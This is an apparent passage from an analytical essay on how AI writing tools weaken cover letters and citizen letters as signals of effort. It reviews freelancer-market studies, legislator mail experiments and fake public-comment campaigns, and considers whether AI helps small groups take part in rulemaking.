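A "clearly better" proposal is one that scores one standard deviation above another. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs at nearly four times the average rate, although workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a top rating. Among proposals written with the website's AI button, those that took longer scored slightly lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers stopped relying on the differences because they were no longer very informative.

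To see who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed the letters, so that employers could judge workers only by price and by visible facts such as country and reputation. In the model, employers then hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers lost out partly because their time tended to cost more, which made it hard for them to compete on price. Visible facts did little to set them apart, since those facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers ended up about as well off as before, because they paid less but got worse work.

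These losses come from a simulation that may overstate them. It estimates a worker's ability partly from the effort put into the proposal, which assumes that effort showed ability. It also removes letters completely, although real employers still gave them some weight in 2024.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured how employers responded when the AI button was introduced, using more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Only workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use the button, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

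Workers who got the button wrote better-tailored letters, and those who had written the most generic ones improved most. Their chance of hearing back from an employer rose by about 5%, but that estimate does not hold up under stricter checks. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. It weakened by 51% among employers who had recently hired on the site and by 28% among those who had not.

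The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the button, but it also weakened by 36% for letters written without it. Some people who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead. Even so, people who still wrote careful letters themselves probably lost part of their advantage because others no longer had to write their own.

Employers turned to workers' records. The link between a worker's reputation score on the site, which reflects past jobs and reviews, and getting a reply grew 22% stronger. This helps established workers and hurts newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 71% of the workers who applied before ChatGPT had never won a job on the site. A talented newcomer used to be able to write a good letter in two minutes, but a work history takes much longer to build.

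Total hiring, completed jobs and wages did not change noticeably in Cui and colleagues' data, so the effects seem to have cancelled out across the market as a whole, though different people may have won the jobs. However, eight months is a short time, and Freelancer.com limits how many applications each worker can send and lets employers consult reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, whose readers have less other information to judge them by.

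Editing an AI draft may still help. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of requesting them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. The editing may not be the cause, though, because people may spend longer on jobs that suit them anyway.

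### Why the first users' gains may not last

Writing help looked much more valuable in an earlier experiment. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in June and July 2021. A randomly chosen half got software that flagged spelling and grammar mistakes and suggested clearer wording in their profiles, which serve as résumés. They were 8% more likely to be hired than the others, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%.

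Employers were no less satisfied afterwards, rating workers from both groups at about 8.84 out of 10. If mistakes in a résumé had been a useful warning, hiding them should have lowered the ratings. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see what an applicant could do.

The experiment compared people who had the tool with people who did not, but it could not measure whether the first group took jobs from the second. Suppose 100 people compete for ten jobs and half of them get the tool. If it makes them 8% more likely to be hired than the rest, they win about 5.2 jobs and the others win about 4.8. Once everyone has the tool, each half wins five again and nobody has an advantage from it.

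Van Inwegen and colleagues expected little harm to other newcomers, since the people in the experiment competed mostly with established workers. The grammar software also differed from the AI button. It corrected sentences, which makes the applicant's own facts easier to read, and employers may still benefit from that when everyone does it. The AI button mentioned details of the job post, which suggests an interest the applicant may not have, and that suggestion becomes worthless when everyone can make it.

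*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in the standard parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less.

### Letters that officials can't tell apart

Politicians have long treated mail as a sign of what voters care about, because writing a letter takes effort. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested in 2020 whether a machine could imitate such letters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and the researchers gave these as examples to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written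 by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators.

Legislators' reply rates to machine-written and human-written letters differed by only 2% overall. They answered both equally often on gun control and health, but answered the machine-written letters about 4% less often on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father. Newer models would rarely make that mistake.

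A reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office may answer every letter politely without acting on any of them. The experiment also took place before legislators had much reason to suspect AI, so it measured how well AI-written letters worked on readers who had not yet adjusted. Van Inwegen and colleagues likewise studied employers who had not yet adjusted. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to give less weight to the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings.

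### When numbers stop meaning support

Floods of fake messages began before language models were good enough to write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021).

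There were fake comments on both sides. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), 8.5 million of them supported repeal. These came from "lead generators", companies that collect people's details for marketers, which the broadband industry had paid more than $4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. On the other side, one college student used a script to produce about seven million comments, nearly as many as the industry's campaign.

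The count was therefore nearly balanced and of almost no use. The commission repealed the rules, as its chairman already wanted to, so the episode can't show how much the comments mattered. Investigators could spot the fakes partly because only 6% of the comments were unique. AI removes that clue, since the cheapest GPT-6 model could write 8.5 million different 500-word letters for about $3,000 at September 2026 prices.

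Real names are harder to get than text, and recent disputes are mostly about names. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered rules on gas appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that most items on the district's agenda get fewer than ten comments.

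The board voted seven to five to reject the rules its staff had recommended. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes the vote and the opponents' wider campaign. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered, but an organised campaign was also pressing the board in other ways. District staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Five answered, and three of those said they had not written, according to Planning Magazine. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and the district did not conclude that AI had written them.

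Advocates in the San Francisco area also allege that a campaign using the platform Speak4 sent officials emails in people's names without their consent (CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign* (2026)). SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

Agencies have started to respond. The South Coast district is considering a system to check that a person sent each comment. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that other agencies are considering software to screen out text that AI may have written. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every federal agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

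Checking who sent a letter makes more sense than checking whether a chatbot wrote it. A borrowed name makes a letter's support false, but a citizen's support is still real if a chatbot helped with the wording. Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of AI detectors at close to 90%. If a detector flagged one in ten human-written letters, an agency that discarded flagged letters would wrongly discard 100 of every 1,000 human-written letters it received. It would also discard real opinions from people who used a chatbot because they write poorly or speak little English.

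Comment totals were sometimes wrong because of how they were counted. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov, the American government's website for proposed rules, asked anyone who attached a file to a comment how many people it represented. They could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the proposal's comment total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that when they tested this on one proposal, its total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

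### What officials may rely on instead

An official who stops trusting letters still has to learn what people want. One way is to meet with lobbyists, and AI can't easily imitate a person the official has known for years. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, found that large firms do most of the lobbying by American companies, and that companies that lobby one year tend to lobby the next. They attribute this persistence to the cost of getting started.

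Suppose hiring a lobbyist costs $100,000 and a proposed rule is worth $10 million to a large manufacturer. The manufacturer breaks even if the lobbyist raises its chance of success by one percentage point, while an association of repair shops with $200,000 at stake would need a 50-point increase. The manufacturer can also use the same lobbyist on the next rule, as a debt buyer uses the same software on its next lawsuit. AI may make the lobbyist's briefing papers cheaper, but it doesn't give officials or judges more time.

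The association may have relied on letters from its members. Suppose letters favour the association 60% of the time and meetings favour the manufacturer 90% of the time. If the official gives the two equal weight, the manufacturer wins 65% of the time. If AI leads the official to cut the weight on letters to a tenth, the manufacturer wins 85% of the time, even though it never used the chatbot that both sides had.

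Direct lobbying could become more valuable in this way, but showing that it already has would require data on meetings and decisions from before and after AI letters became common. Officials could also turn to polls, which reach people who would never write or lobby. That would help a large group with little money, if someone pays for the poll.

### Rules that small groups could not read before

The most promising reply is that AI can help people take part who otherwise would not. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) accept that a chatbot could strengthen civic life by explaining a complicated bureaucracy or helping someone write to an official.

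The case is strongest for comments on proposed rules, because their value does not have to depend on effort or numbers. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and focuses on the substance of the distinct arguments. Both read and answered comments when they worked for the federal government, and they say that only a few in the largest batches contain information that could improve a rule.

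A bakery could supply some of that information. Suppose a 300-page proposal includes two paragraphs about commercial ovens. A consultant who charges $200 an hour and needs twenty hours to read the proposal would cost $4,000, so the owner would never learn about those paragraphs. A chatbot can find them in minutes. The owner can then tell the agency what it may not know, such as how long an oven lasts and what a new one costs. The agency can check those facts, so it doesn't matter how easy they were to write down.

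There is little direct evidence that this happens. The closest comparison is with the federal courts, where many more people sued without a lawyer once AI was available but did not win more often. Comments could work better, because the bakery already has the facts it needs, while many litigants lacked evidence or procedural knowledge. But if staff have time to study only 1,000 of 20,000 comments, a useful one has a one-in-twenty chance of a careful reading unless the agency can sort them well.

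### Verdict

Equal access to AI writing narrows the differences between letters, but once readers stop trusting letters, it increases the advantage of people with a reputation or connections. There is good evidence that cover letters have become more alike and that employers have turned towards reputation, though all of it comes from one website for short jobs. Able newcomers lose the most. AI letters to officials can pass as human ones, and the number of letters is easy to inflate, but the evidence doesn't yet show that lobbyists have gained.

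The effects cancel out between applicants with similar work histories, who now send equally good letters to employers who give those letters less weight. AI can make the contest more equal where the reader checks what the writer offers. An agency can check a fact about ovens, for example, and an employer can test an applicant with a short paid trial. Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring through such trials, which would give able newcomers a new way to stand out.
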